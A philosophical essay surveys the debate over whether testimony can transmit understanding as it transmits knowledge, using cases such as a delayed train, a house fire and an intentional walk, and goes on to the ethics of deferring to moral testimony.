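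Pritchard's evidence about knowledge includes a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Jenny arrives at the train station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the area and tells her the way, and Jenny believes him. Most people would say that she now knows where the tower is. Lackey concludes that Jenny deserves no credit for this knowledge. Pritchard says only that the credit is not primarily hers, since her belief is true mainly because the passer-by knew the way. If understanding is always primarily to the credit of the person who understands, nobody could gain it the way Jenny learns where the tower is.

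Hazlett doubts that understanding is always an achievement. Suppose you come home to find your pillow in tatters and your dog nibbling a scrap of it. You understand at once why the pillow is destroyed, without overcoming any obstacle. Pritchard could reply that achievements don't have to feel difficult. He says that Tiger Woods achieves something when he sinks a long putt, even if Woods finds it easy, because it takes significant ability. Perhaps seeing at a glance what the dog has done also takes considerable ability, which we overlook because almost every adult has it.

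However, in *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd uses the same golfer against the argument. An expert may understand a new result in her field as soon as a colleague tells her about it. If Woods's putt is a strong achievement, so is this, because she draws on abilities that took years to develop. She deserves much of the credit even though she learned the result from a colleague. Pritchard could avoid this by saying that easy successes are not strong achievements. But then experts would become less able to gain new understanding of their subjects as their expertise grew, which is hard to believe.

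Critics also argue that accepting testimony takes work. Hazlett says the hearer must have the concepts to form the belief, work out what the speaker means, and assess whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. Grimm illustrates the need for concepts with the statement that phonemes can take variant allophones, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know any linguistics. Even simple sentences need interpretation. In an example from Andrew Peet, Sally says she is hungry and Matt tells her there isn't any food. He obviously doesn't mean there is none in the world, but he might mean there is none in the house, or only that there is none he is willing to share.

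Philosophers disagree about how much work a hearer must do to assess a speaker. Boyd reports that Robert Audi compares the hearer's background beliefs to a trap door that normally stays open and shuts only if something seems wrong. Elizabeth Fricker requires hearers to continually evaluate the speaker's trustworthiness. Lackey thinks hearers need some positive reasons for accepting what the speaker says.

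So gaining knowledge from a speaker can be hard, but it may be the wrong kind of work. Suppose the passer-by has a strong accent and gives Jenny vague directions, and she isn't sure whether he is joking. If she works out what he means and rightly decides to trust him, her achievement lies in interpreting and judging a stranger, not in working out for herself where the tower is. Pessimists can therefore replace the claim that nothing gained by testimony is an achievement with the narrower claim that accepting something on trust does not by itself involve working out anything about the subject. Grimm accepts that the work differs in kind, since gaining knowledge from a speaker involves recovering what the speaker means, and gaining understanding involves piecing connections together. But once pessimists appeal to this difference, the idea of achievement adds little, because what matters is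 again whether the hearer sees the connection.

Credit for a success can also be shared. In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti (2021) notes that when Roger Federer hits a winner in a grand slam final, he alone gets the credit for the shot, however much he owes to his coaches. But Fabio Grosso shares the credit for his goal against Germany in the 2006 World Cup with Andrea Pirlo, whose brilliant pass set it up. Malfatti thinks that credit for understanding can be shared in the same way.

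She also distinguishes ways in which one person can depend on another. In one example, a stranger at an airport tells her that her flight will leave from a different gate, and she gets up and reads the screen herself instead of taking his word for it. Without him she would probably have missed the flight, but her knowledge rests on what she saw. In another, a pillar blocks her view of the stage at the theatre. The woman in the next seat whispers that Othello has just killed Desdemona, so her knowledge of the killing rests on what her neighbour saw.

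Malfatti argues that people can depend on others for understanding in all the ways they depend on them for knowledge. But Burnyeat's pupil is like the traveller who reads the screen, because he no longer relies on the teacher once he sees how the steps of the proof fit together. Someone trying to understand a fire may know how loose connections get hot but still depend entirely on an investigator for the fact that there was one behind the kitchen wall, just as Malfatti depends on her neighbour for what happened to Desdemona.

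### Effort and trust

In an earlier article, Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, rejects the argument that speakers can't pass on grasping, along with two others. One of these is about effort:

1. Gaining understanding takes more cognitive effort than gaining knowledge by testimony.
2. A speaker has not transmitted something if the hearer had to do that much of the work.
3. So testimony does not transmit understanding as it transmits knowledge.

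*Knowledge Versus Understanding*, which is about moral progress, offers a reason to accept the premise about effort. If understanding even one inference requires accurate answers to many hypothetical questions, then understanding requires taking in more than merely knowing does. But this supports only the claim that understanding is usually harder to acquire, not that testimony never transmits it. Malfatti, whom Tanigawa quotes, thinks the argument seems compelling because philosophers have compared easy cases of knowledge with hard cases of understanding. One of her counterexamples is the statement that we cannot observe a superposition because of decoherence, a phenomenon in quantum physics. Most people would find it much harder to come to know this from a physicist than to understand what happened to the pillow.

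The other premise depends on what transmission is. According to Tanigawa, Malfatti distinguishes a strict conception from a liberal one. On the strict conception, the hearer must depend fully on the speaker, who gets all the credit. Speakers would then hardly ever transmit even knowledge, since hearers nearly always contribute something. The liberal conception requires only that testimony play a robust and salient causal role in the hearer's coming to know or understand. Malfatti sees no reason to think that understanding fails to meet this requirement.

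The liberal conception seems too generous, at least as Tanigawa states it. The stranger at the airport plays a robust and salient causal role in Malfatti's learning about her gate. But when Malfatti later discusses the case, she says that she did the relevant work herself and that her knowledge rests on evidence she gathered. If the stranger counts as having transmitted his knowledge, then the liberal conception leaves out the difference pessimists care about, between accepting someone's word and checking for oneself.

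The argument from trust runs roughly as follows:

1. When a speaker transmits something by testimony, the hearer accepts it because they trust the speaker, not because of reasons of their own.
2. A person who understands something sees the reasons for themselves, so they can't hold it on trust.
3. So a speaker cannot transmit understanding by testimony.

Hazlett's account of testimony gives reason to think that trust and understanding are compatible. He thinks beliefs based on testimony have three distinctive features, which understanding sometimes shares. If you understand something through my explanation, you accept the explanation only as long as you find me credible. You may also refer anyone who asks for the underlying evidence to me, and you may blame me if I misled you.

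This fits an investigator's account of a fire well. If he turns out to have invented the loose connection, the hearer must abandon the explanation and is entitled to blame him. It doesn't fit the algebra or philosophical arguments. *Philosophical producers, philosophical consumers, and the metaphilosophical value of original texts* discusses an argument in which a speaker reasons from his knowledge that he has a hand to the conclusion that there is an external world. A listener who wants to know whether the conclusion follows can check the steps herself, whatever she thinks of the speaker. So it seems that people can take the facts in an explanation on trust while seeing for themselves how those facts fit together.

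Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replies to Malfatti in the same volume of *Theoria*. He constructs a stronger version of one of the arguments she rejects. He thinks this version escapes her objection, but he rejects it too. He concludes that if speakers cannot transmit understanding, the nature of epistemic trust is not the reason. He also points out that Malfatti gives no positive argument that speakers can transmit understanding. He supplies one for her, but thinks a puzzle about such transmission remains.

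Another response is that understanding involves a different kind of trust. According to *Trust and the epistemic goods*, a speaker who invites you to trust her for the sake of understanding is asking you to take something, such as a model, seriously as a means of exploring the world, rather than to believe her. This plausibly describes much good teaching, but pessimists can accept it. If the hearer uses the model to look for herself, she has not acquired her understanding in the way that the passenger acquires his knowledge of the train.

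### Feelings, acquaintance and diagrams

Three further arguments are weaker. Hazlett considers the idea that understanding requires a sense of understanding, which nobody can transmit by testimony. For example, a driver pulls out in an old car that lurches and strains, then realises with an "a-ha!" that the parking brake is still on. As Hazlett says, the feeling seems to result from the driver's coming to understand, so it is not part of the understanding itself. Someone who sees the dog with the pillow may understand without this feeling. Psychologists have studied how well the feeling indicates understanding, but this argument fails whatever they find.

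Plato's remark that only an eyewitness could know about the robbery suggests an argument from acquaintance. You can't become acquainted with the streets of Kinshasa by listening to someone who has walked them. If understanding were a form of acquaintance, you couldn't get it by listening either. But people understand historical events that happened before they were born, and a parent can understand why there are no ice cream bars left without having seen the children take them. It also isn't clear what acquaintance with natural selection would be.

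Another version of the argument makes acquaintance a necessary basis for understanding instead of a form of it. Hazlett allows that you may have to watch basketball's triangle offense to understand why it works. But there are also things you can reasonably believe only if you have seen them. He mentions the film *The Matrix*, in which Morpheus says nobody can be told what the Matrix is. The point would be that no testimony gives strong enough evidence for something so incredible. Such cases limit what people can know by testimony as well as what they can understand, so they don't distinguish the two.

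Finally, if understanding is non-propositional, as Zagzebski's remarks about diagrams suggest, and everything people get by testimony is propositional, then nobody gets understanding by testimony. Hazlett replies that "propositional" is ambiguous, since it might mean either having the structure of a sentence or being capable of truth or falsity.

People know plenty of truths they can't put into sentences. Hazlett knows exactly where Traverse City is, but to tell you he has to point to a spot on his hand, which is shaped like Michigan's Lower Peninsula. He can tell you what millipedes look like by pointing to a picture and saying, "They look like this." If such pointing counts as testimony, testimony isn't limited to what sentences can express. If it doesn't, testimony can't transmit some propositional knowledge either, and pessimists again have no contrast between understanding and knowledge.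 The argument is also implausible for simple cases. To understand why the pillow is in tatters, you may need only the proposition that the dog chewed it up.

### What survives

Tanigawa accepts that the argument from achievement fails, and defends pessimism in another way. He distinguishes objective justification, which links a belief reliably to the truth, from subjective justification, which a belief has when it meets the believer's own standards for what is true or false. He then argues as follows:

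1. Testimony cannot transmit subjective justification in the way it transmits objective justification.
2. Knowledge requires objective justification.
3. Understanding requires subjective justification.
4. So testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge.

On this view, the father's words give his son the objective justification he needs in order to know about the wiring, but not the subjective justification he would need in order to understand the fire. Tanigawa's argument has an advantage over the arguments from achievement and effort, because it doesn't assume that understanding is always hard or that gaining knowledge is always easy.

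One objection is that the son may well have subjective justification, since he thinks his father is reliable. Tanigawa replies that this isn't the father's justification, so the father hasn't transmitted it. A further problem is that someone can have good reasons for believing an explanation without grasping how it works. The investigator who has little idea how a loose connection gets hot still has excellent reasons, by his own standards, for believing that the wiring caused the fire. So if he doesn't fully understand the fire, it isn't because he lacks subjective justification for his belief about its cause.

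Burnyeat was pointing to the gap between believing an explanation and seeing how it works. His argument holds up best if pessimists give up the claim that understanding always takes effort or practice. Grimm is right that hearers need preparation for both knowledge and understanding. The passenger has to know the guard's language and have reason to trust him. But any two passengers who take in what the guard says, and are right to trust him, will both know that the train is late. Likewise, two people can take in the sentence about the faulty wiring, be equally right to trust the speaker, and both know that the wiring caused the fire. Yet only one of them may understand why the house burned down, because the other cannot see how faulty wiring leads to a fire.

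Pessimists can therefore still argue that understanding requires more of the hearer than knowledge does. A hearer can come to know that an explanation is correct by accepting it from someone who knows that it is, but he may still not understand. To understand, he must also see how the explanation works, which takes abilities that the speaker's word alone may not supply. If he already has those abilities, a single sentence could be all he needs.

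## How telling and explaining can produce understanding

Hearers often need only one sentence to understand something, and optimists base much of their case on such examples. In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd calls understanding easy when it takes little effort and no special background. Suppose a friend leaves home unusually early and tells you that there are roadworks and she wanted to beat the traffic. You now understand why she left early. Understanding why Russell's paradox is a reason to reject naive set theory would take you much longer.

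Boyd accepts that nobody can transmit a grasp, including your friend's grasp of how roadworks lead to early starts. He claims that when something is easy enough, making sense of the words already involves all the grasping you need. In his phrase, you "slot in" the new information among connections you already grasp, so you don't have to put it together afterwards.

The same thing can happen with a difficult subject if the hearer is good at it. Boyd imagines an experienced boxer who learns that beating a left-hander is like beating a right-hander, except that you counter the left instead of the right. She may understand at once how to do it, while a less experienced boxer might have to spar with a left-hander first. So Boyd adds a second category, understanding that is easy for a particular hearer.

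His intentional walk in baseball fits this category well. The novice couldn't see why the pitcher gave a strong hitter a free trip to first base. Suppose the woman in the next seat has followed baseball for years but has never come across an intentional walk. She knows that the runner on third can stay there when the batter walks to an empty first base, and that one more out will end the inning. When she hears that this batter is dangerous and the next one is weak, she has nothing left to work out. The novice, told the same thing, may have to ask what happens to the runner. A cricket follower could be worse off than the novice. In cricket, a ball bowled too wide gives the other side a run, so he may think the pitcher has given away four runs.

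Boyd concludes that Indirectness is false as a general thesis, because the regular spectator gets her understanding directly from what she is told. He concedes that an expert talking to a novice may only be able to prepare the novice to understand.

### A delayed train and a mild flu

Grimm was once waiting at Paddington for an Underground train to King's Cross when a voice over the intercom announced that a passenger's illness had delayed it. The announcer told passengers with tickets to go up one flight of stairs, leave by the exit on the left and take the 205 bus. Grimm says the two-sentence announcement gave him an understanding of why the train was late and the know-how to reach King's Cross without it. He thinks it did the same for everyone else on the platform, since they all went up the stairs and found the bus.

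The fact that people trooped off to the bus is evidence only that they had learned how to get to King's Cross. Someone with no idea how one person's illness could stop a train would have caught the bus too. But probably few people on the platform lacked that understanding. Similar exchanges are common in conversation. You ask a colleague why she is late and she says "traffic", or you ask why a dish is so spicy and learn that the cook put jalapeños in it.

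One might object that these hearers gain only trivial understanding. The diner knows that jalapeños made the dish hot but may know nothing about the chemistry. Grimm replies that passing on a little understanding is still passing on understanding, just as giving someone a mild case of the flu is still giving them the flu. The passengers can now rule out a terrorist incident, faulty equipment and a strike. They are also better placed to learn more, such as what kind of illness it was and how exactly it held up the train.

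This reply sets too low a standard for understanding. The son in the house fire case can also rule out alternatives, because he knows that the wiring caused the fire and therefore that an arsonist didn't. If that is enough for mild understanding, he has it too. Grimm might accept this, but then the train case is no better an example than the fire case.

The train announcement is a better example, because the passengers can do more than rule things out. They can imagine staff holding the train at a platform to look after someone, and they can guess that the delay would have been shorter if the person had felt well enough to walk off. They didn't learn any of this from the announcement. Grimm agrees that the speaker in such cases relies on a rich network of understanding that the hearer already has, and adds something to it. Before the announcement, none of the passengers understood why the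 train was late. Afterwards they did, and all they had done in between was accept what they heard. This counts against a pessimist who might say that, because they relied on what they already understood, they received only a fact.

Pessimists could also insist that shallow explanations don't provide understanding. Boyd discusses a claim by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo that understanding why something is so requires a deeper explanation than knowing why does. He sees no reason why there can't be simple things to understand, and he adds that his argument doesn't need them, because experts can often explain in depth what they have only just heard from a colleague. I think the second reply is stronger, since it doesn't depend on whether the diner counts as understanding the dish.

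### Prepared hearers

Grimm generalises from these examples that speakers can easily transmit understanding to hearers who are suitably prepared (he says "primed"), but that doing so is difficult or impossible otherwise. He says the same about know-how and propositional knowledge.

People rarely notice when testimony fails to pass on propositional knowledge, because speakers usually have a sense of what their audience can take in. Speakers also consider their audience when they try to pass on understanding. Experts in quantum mechanics, for example, don't normally try to explain it to nine-year-olds.

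Grimm objects that other philosophers choose their examples unevenly, illustrating the transmission of knowledge with hearers who are ready for it and the transmission of understanding or know-how with hearers who are not. One such pair is the passenger who learns that his train is late and the small boy who hears about the wiring. Grimm concludes that hearers always have to do some of the work themselves, even to acquire a piece of propositional knowledge. He finds the same idea in Aristotle, who held that teaching by reasoning always presupposes that the pupil already knows something.

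This seems right so far, but Grimm also says that the apparent differences between knowledge and know-how disappear if we hold the hearer's preparation constant, and he treats understanding the same way. The house fire is a counterexample, because the son is fully prepared to learn from his father's sentence that faulty wiring caused the fire, but not to understand why the house burned down.

Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, illustrates the same difference by comparing two principles. Many philosophers accept something like the principle that if a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it on her word with no good reason to doubt it, the hearer knows it too. The matching principle for understanding would be that if a speaker understands a subject, and a hearer believes what she says about it with no good reason to doubt her, the hearer understands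 the subject too.

Gordon thinks the second principle is so obviously false that there is no point in proposing it. As an undergraduate she had trouble with anomalous monism, Donald Davidson's theory of how mind and body are related. She listened carefully and trusted her professor's description of the theory, but she understood it only after going home and drawing several diagrams.

The principle about knowledge has critics too. Gordon repeats Jennifer Lackey's case of Bill, who is so obsessed with his neighbour Jill that no evidence could make him distrust her. Jill truthfully tells him that she saw an orca while out boating. Bill believes her, but he doesn't seem to know it, because he would have believed whatever she said. Still, Lackey's counterexample depends on a very unusual person, whereas counterexamples to the principle about understanding can be found in any lecture hall.

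The principle about understanding would be more plausible if it required the hearer to already grasp how things of this kind work. The regular baseball spectator meets that condition, but the novice doesn't. Optimists can regard this grasp as ordinary preparation, like knowing the language. Pessimists can answer that the condition requires hearers to already have what pessimists say testimony cannot supply. Gordon is also discussing whole subjects, for which few beginners will meet the condition, and Boyd agrees that nobody is likely to come to understand all of baseball or quantum mechanics from a single exchange.

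### Telling and explaining

People who don't meet the condition can ask for an explanation. Hazlett thinks pessimists ignore this because they have an "overly simple model of testimony", in which a speaker says that something is so and the hearer believes it. Explaining often involves more than stating that one thing is so because of another. For example, Hitchcock is said to have explained suspense by comparing two cases of a bomb under a table. The audience feels surprise if the bomb goes off and suspense if it doesn't. In an example Hazlett takes from Adam Green, a father explaining his daughter's personality refuses to say whether she is an introvert. He says she steals the show at dinner parties, but they exhaust her and she sometimes slips away for a break.

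Hazlett says that defining "testimony" to exclude explanations would make pessimism uninteresting. He asks instead whether explanations share his three marks of testimony: the hearer depends on the speaker's credibility, is entitled to refer challenges to the speaker, and is entitled to blame the speaker for errors. If you believe a history professor who tells you that General Grant was drunk at West Point, your belief has all three. Hazlett says that they are missing when someone persuades you with an argument, although you still depend on the other person.

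Understanding an explanation could be more like taking a professor's word for something or more like being persuaded by an argument. Hazlett thinks it is sometimes like taking the professor's word. He says that a hearer may refer questions back to the speaker, even questions about connections the hearer now seems to see.

The baseball example suggests that the answer differs between parts of the same explanation. The novice takes his companion's word that the next batter is weak. This belief has all three marks: he will drop it if he learns that his companion confused two players, he can refer a sceptical neighbour to his companion, and he can complain if his companion made it up.

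The novice also comes to see that if the next batter is weak, it is safer to pitch to him with two outs. Like a pupil who sees a step in a proof, he could keep this understanding even if his companion turned out to be a fraud. If someone asks him why a weak next batter matters and he says "ask my friend", he probably hasn't understood. It is less clear who is to blame if the companion's reasoning contained a mistake. The novice might fairly be annoyed, but he thought he could see for himself that the reasoning worked, so some of the fault is his.

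In Hills's terms, the novice gains knowledge by transmission if he believes that the walk was a sensible decision only because his companion thinks so, and he then knows it second-hand. He gains it by propagation if he can see for himself that it follows from what he has heard about the two batters. His knowledge of the connection is then first-hand, even though what he knows about the batters is not. One conversation can therefore involve both methods. The length of an explanation doesn't determine which method has succeeded, since Burnyeat's pupil heard an entire proof and took all of it second-hand.

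Hazlett is therefore right that understanding gained from an explanation often bears his three marks. Take away the facts that the novice accepted on trust, and he no longer understands why this pitcher walked this batter. But the marks belong to those facts, and his grasp of how they fit together doesn't share them. (Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, asks whether people who trust moral testimony can pass blame and requests for justification back to the speaker, and develops an account based on shared agency.)

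### A teacher who rejects her own lesson

A speaker might therefore grasp a theory without believing it. *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti 2019) describes a science teacher, Lilith, whose principal asks her to run a seminar on climate change. Lilith masters the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She can say how the theory's claims depend on one another and what would follow if they were true. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a glacier and tell her students how long it would last if emissions didn't fall. But outside the classroom she is a climate change denier who thinks the warming is natural and will reverse itself.

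Malfatti says Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, much as a historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory without believing it. Unlike the historian, Lilith is wrong to reject the theory. Philosophers who think understanding is factive will say she does not understand climate change because her beliefs about its causes are false. Malfatti thinks other philosophers should agree, because Lilith cannot rebut the theory she rejects and disregards experts who have considered far more evidence than she has.

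In class, Lilith states that human activity is warming the planet without adding "according to the theory", so her students naturally assume that she believes it. They don't trust her blindly, and when something puzzles them they ask questions until she has shown them how it fits. They end up grasping the theory as well as she does and also believing it, which she doesn't. Malfatti concludes that they understand climate change although their teacher doesn't.

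Malfatti extends the story to answer a possible objection, that Lilith is only passing on what climate scientists already understand. Lilith's sister, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that the rat population in the south of the country is growing fast. No one else has paid much attention to this. Lilith works out that, if the theory is right, rising temperatures and water shortages may have killed off the cats that eat the rats. If this explanation is correct and she gives it to her class, the students will be the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

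The story is a good counterexample to the idea that you can only give people an understanding that you have yourself, but it gives less support to optimism. Malfatti says that Lilith transmits her understanding of the theory but generates her students' understanding of climate change, since she has none to transmit. She transmits the first by teaching, with plenty of questions and answers, and Malfatti says only that the students will "probably" come to understand the theory. Lilith's bare word adds belief, and pessimists already accept that people get beliefs that way.

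### Questions in the counselling room

Lilith's students needed to ask questions, and teachers often ask them too. The philosopher Katherine Hawley has observed that even broad accounts of testimony cover only statements, not genuine questions. Gordon therefore thinks it is a mistake to consider only testimony when asking how people come to understand things through one another. Her main example is counselling.

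Suppose a client says that he is left out at work because his colleagues dislike him. The counsellor asks whether he has any evidence that they do, and he may realise that he has none. The counsellor might then ask what he would advise someone else in his situation to do. Gordon suggests that this question could help a client whose low self-esteem prevents him from seeing that his actions are reasonable. She calls such an obstacle a block to grasping. A person with a block may have all the relevant facts but be unable to connect them, often because of a false assumption. The cricket follower at the baseball game has a block of this kind, and his neighbour can remove it by telling him that wide pitches don't score runs.

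Counsellors also suggest interpretations. After sessions about a client's childhood and his job, a counsellor might see a link between how his parents disciplined him and how he reacts when he thinks his superiors are displeased. The client thinks this is nearly right and adds a memory of a frightening aunt, which brings both of them closer to understanding. Counsellors may also teach a client some theory, such as the idea that a family works as a single emotional unit. He might later use it to make sense of a romance he never mentioned in the sessions, and so understand something his counsellor doesn't. Gordon concludes that understanding is sometimes a joint effort, for which the collaboration deserves more credit than either person does.

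Counsellors offer interpretations tentatively, with phrases such as "I wonder if", because some clients will accept a wrong one on the counsellor's authority. The counsellor is trying to avoid what Hazlett considers the marks of testimony. She doesn't vouch for the interpretation, so the client can't refer challenges back to her and has little ground for blaming her if it is wrong. If he comes to understand himself better this way, he doesn't do so by testimony, even on Hazlett's broad view of it.

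The example is weak partly because it is hard to check whether clients do understand themselves better. Gordon relies mainly on textbooks and research about counselling technique, which describe what counsellors do and hope to achieve. The story about the aunt might make excellent sense to the counsellor and the client and still be false. The client would then feel strongly that he understood why he is afraid of his boss, but he would be mistaken.

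### How much turns on the word "testimony"

Pessimists and optimists could agree about everything that happens in the counselling room and still disagree about whether to call it testimony. In the narrow sense that the dispute began with, a hearer gets something by testimony when he believes what a speaker says because she says it. Counselling is mostly not testimony in this sense, and neither is much of Lilith's teaching, so pessimists can accept both as propagation. If "testimony" covers every use of words that helps someone to understand, then people do gain understanding by testimony, and Zagzebski never denied that good teachers help their students. Hazlett's sense is between these two, since it includes explanations that hearers accept partly on trust.

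*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly distinguishes between deferential and cooperative testimony, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. A pessimist could agree but call the cooperative kind teaching rather than testimony.

The dispute about explanations and conversations is therefore largely verbal, but the dispute about the delayed train is not. The passengers believe the announcement because they trust the person who made it, which is testimony in the narrowest sense, and they come to understand why their train is late. A pessimist who denies that testimony gave them this understanding must say either that they don't understand, which is implausible, or that they did further work after taking in the announcement, and there is no sign that they did. So pessimism is false if it means that testimony can never transmit understanding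 in the way it transmits knowledge.

The weaker claim that understanding requires more of the hearer than knowledge does is still true, since he must also grasp how such a cause could have such an effect. Hills may have meant little more than this about understanding why, at least in a passage Grimm quotes, where she writes that testimony alone is "not normally enough" for acquiring abilities.

### Hearers who lack the concepts

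Both sides can therefore accept that how well an explanation works depends on what the hearer already grasps. Someone who lacks many of the concepts it uses may gain less understanding from it.

A listener who lacks the concepts used in an explanation may not even gain knowledge from it, just as someone who knows no linguistics learns nothing from a remark about allophones. With a little more background, he might know that each statement in the explanation is true but not see how any of them bears on the others. The speaker can stop to explain the missing concepts, but those explanations also use concepts, and the listener may lack some of those. Listeners with the least background therefore need the longest explanations, which they are also the least able to follow.

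Small differences in preparation also matter more as an explanation gets longer. Suppose a hearer must follow every step of a ten-step explanation, and has a 90% chance of having the background for each step, independently of the others. His chance of following the whole explanation is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps it falls to about 12%. For a hearer with a 99% chance at each step, the figures are about 90% and 82%. This example is simplified, since people can often miss a step and still get the main idea, and gaps in background tend to occur together. But two people who seem almost equally well prepared could still get very different amounts out of a long explanation.

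Repeating the explanation won't help a hearer who lacks a concept, and adding detail may not help unless it happens to be the right detail. The novice at the baseball game may need to know only that the man on third can stay where he is. In conversation, the novice can ask, or his companion can notice that he looks puzzled. Someone writing for strangers has to guess what they will be missing, and an explanation that is enough for one reader will be tedious for another.

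A hearer with a block may not realise he has missed anything. The cricket follower recognises all the words and thinks the pitcher has given away four runs to avoid one dangerous batter. He will probably say that this was a stupid decision and that the explanation makes no sense. A baseball expert might also reject the explanation, because she knows that the next batter is better than he looks. Their neighbour can't tell from the rejections alone which of them has misunderstood him and which has found a mistake. He would have to ask them what they think happened on the field.

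## Moral testimony and the value of seeing the reasons for oneself

Many philosophers think that people lose something when they take another person's word on a moral question, even if the speaker is reliable and the hearer gains knowledge. By contrast, the passengers at Paddington lost nothing by taking the announcer's word for why their train was late.

The usual example is Eleanor, from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor likes meat, but it has recently occurred to her that eating it may be morally questionable. Instead of thinking the question through, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor takes her word for it because the friend can usually be trusted.

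Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't if Eleanor had asked the same friend for directions to the station. In a 2013 survey of the debate, Hills points out that nobody objects to trusting a friend about whether animals can suffer, or to hearing a friend's moral advice and then assessing it for oneself. But it seems odd to accept a moral conclusion purely because someone else holds it, without hearing any reasons for it. Hills calls this trusting pure moral testimony.

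One possible explanation is that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to give. But then it would be sensible to stop making moral judgements, whereas Eleanor's critics want her to make one herself. Another is that reliable moral judges are hard to identify. That may be true, but Hills replies that the same worry applies to Eleanor's own judgement. Hills concludes that Eleanor is missing something even if her friend is right and Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong.

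### What Eleanor lacks

In outline, Hills reasons like this:

1. By taking a reliable person's word, someone can come to know that an action is right or wrong.
2. Morally worthy action and a fully good character both require an understanding of why actions are right or wrong.
3. Taking someone's word does not usually give a person that understanding.
4. So mature adults have reason not to settle moral questions by deference.

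The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks his action is right but not morally worthy.

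Hills makes a similar point about character, arguing that a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly rather than through other people's judgements. She describes such a person as "her own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects with Aristotle's comparison of the virtuous person to a carpenter's rule.

Pessimism enters this argument only as the third premise, and the weak version is enough. Eleanor's friend gave her a conclusion and no reasons, so there was no explanation for her to grasp. The argument as a whole is about what is worth having, and that doesn't follow from any fact about what speakers can transmit. Nobody can learn to juggle just by believing a juggler, but few people are worse off for not juggling. Nor does unease about Eleanor show that pessimism is true, since the unease may have other sources. (Writers on moral testimony often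 use "pessimism" for the view that moral deference is itself objectionable. That is closer to Hills's conclusion than to her third premise, and the word keeps its earlier meaning here.)

Hills wrote in 2009 that it is "unacceptable" for adults who can think about moral questions themselves to refuse to do so. In 2013 she takes a weaker position, that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and she compares it with drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine. Some intemperate people should try to do the same, because they will manage it and become more temperate, but others would fail and should do something else. Likewise, some people should practise making moral judgements, and others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014), which defends the case against moral deference, also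 allows that a virtuous person will sometimes properly rely on the views of others.

### Whether deference costs anything

Eleanor didn't understand why eating meat is wrong before she spoke to her friend, so she can't have lost any understanding by believing what the friend said. Knowing the answer might even make the reasons easier to find. If she had already understood why it is wrong, hearing a reliable friend agree would not have reduced her understanding. The value of understanding therefore gives her a reason to go beyond her friend's word, but not to ignore it.

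Hills could answer that the problem is making a habit of relying on testimony. She thinks people acquire the abilities that make up moral understanding by practising, and someone who always asks a friend gets no practice. But taking another person's word can be part of practising. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) gives the example of someone learning to read X-rays, who does well to ask an experienced supervisor about the difficult ones. Sliwa thinks people can get better at recognising rude emails or sexist remarks in the same way, by relying at first on a friend who is good at it.

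Sliwa denies that moral testimony poses any general problem, and she supports this with more ordinary cases than Eleanor's. In one, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding. Sara's family, the less wealthy of the two, has offered a sum that will cover less than half the cost, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for more. They don't trust their own judgement because they stand to gain if the answer is yes, so they ask a friend, which seems perfectly sensible.

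According to Hills, taking advice differs from trusting testimony because a person who takes advice scrutinises it and uses it to guide her own reflection. Sliwa replies that Tom and Sara may do better to avoid more reflection. If self-interest has already biased their reasoning, self-interest may also lead them to reason their way out of an unwelcome answer.

Sliwa argues that Eleanor's case seems odd because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat. If Eleanor had asked a different sensible friend, she might have come to believe the opposite. The same problem arises outside morality. If distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is by Monet, its owner can't settle the question by picking one of them.

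In another of Sliwa's cases, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining an expensive suit. Sliwa thinks the shocking thing is that Sam needs to ask. Since he doesn't know, asking is the best thing he can do, just as a severely colour-blind person does well to ask almost anyone else about colours.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, suspects that this leaves Sliwa with nothing to defend. If the answer is obvious, there is something wrong with a person who has to ask, and if it is controversial, asking doesn't help. But the wedding case seems to fall in between, since the answer is neither obvious nor publicly controversial.

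Fileva's better objection is that convenience is no reason to defer on moral questions. At a restaurant, you can let a friend work out the tip because you don't feel like doing it, but that isn't an acceptable reason to let her work out whether a war is just. Fileva concludes that moral deference always needs a justification, though one is often available, while deference about sums needs none. This fits the wedding case, because Tom and Sara have thought about the question and have a good reason to distrust themselves. It also explains what is wrong in Eleanor's case, since she didn't bother to think.

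David Enoch, whose argument Fileva reports, thinks that high moral stakes can justify deferring to someone else's moral judgement. Suppose a politician voting on whether to go to war would be right 70 times out of 100 on her own judgement, and knows an adviser who would be right 85 times. If she defers, she cuts her wrong votes from 30 to 15. She may also lose the moral worth that Hills describes, but people who would have died in an unjust war gain nothing from her having made up her own mind. If she insisted on deciding for herself, she would be putting her own moral standing ahead of their lives.

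Hills's later position is compatible with this, since a reason not to defer may be weaker than a reason to avoid killing people. But the politician must also know that the adviser is more reliable, and this condition is harder to meet. She may have no good way of finding out on a question as controversial as whether a war is just.

### Acting on reasons learned from others

Even if people should sometimes defer, they might then act less well than someone who sees the reasons for themselves. Julia Markovits denies this for at least some cases. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, her word gives the patient a good reason to do so, and a patient who acts on that reason has apparently done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that Markovits may be unable to account for the difference between the doctor, who responds to facts about the medicine, and the patient, who responds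 only to the doctor. But a difference in expertise need not be a difference in moral worth, since patients are no less admirable for knowing little pharmacology.

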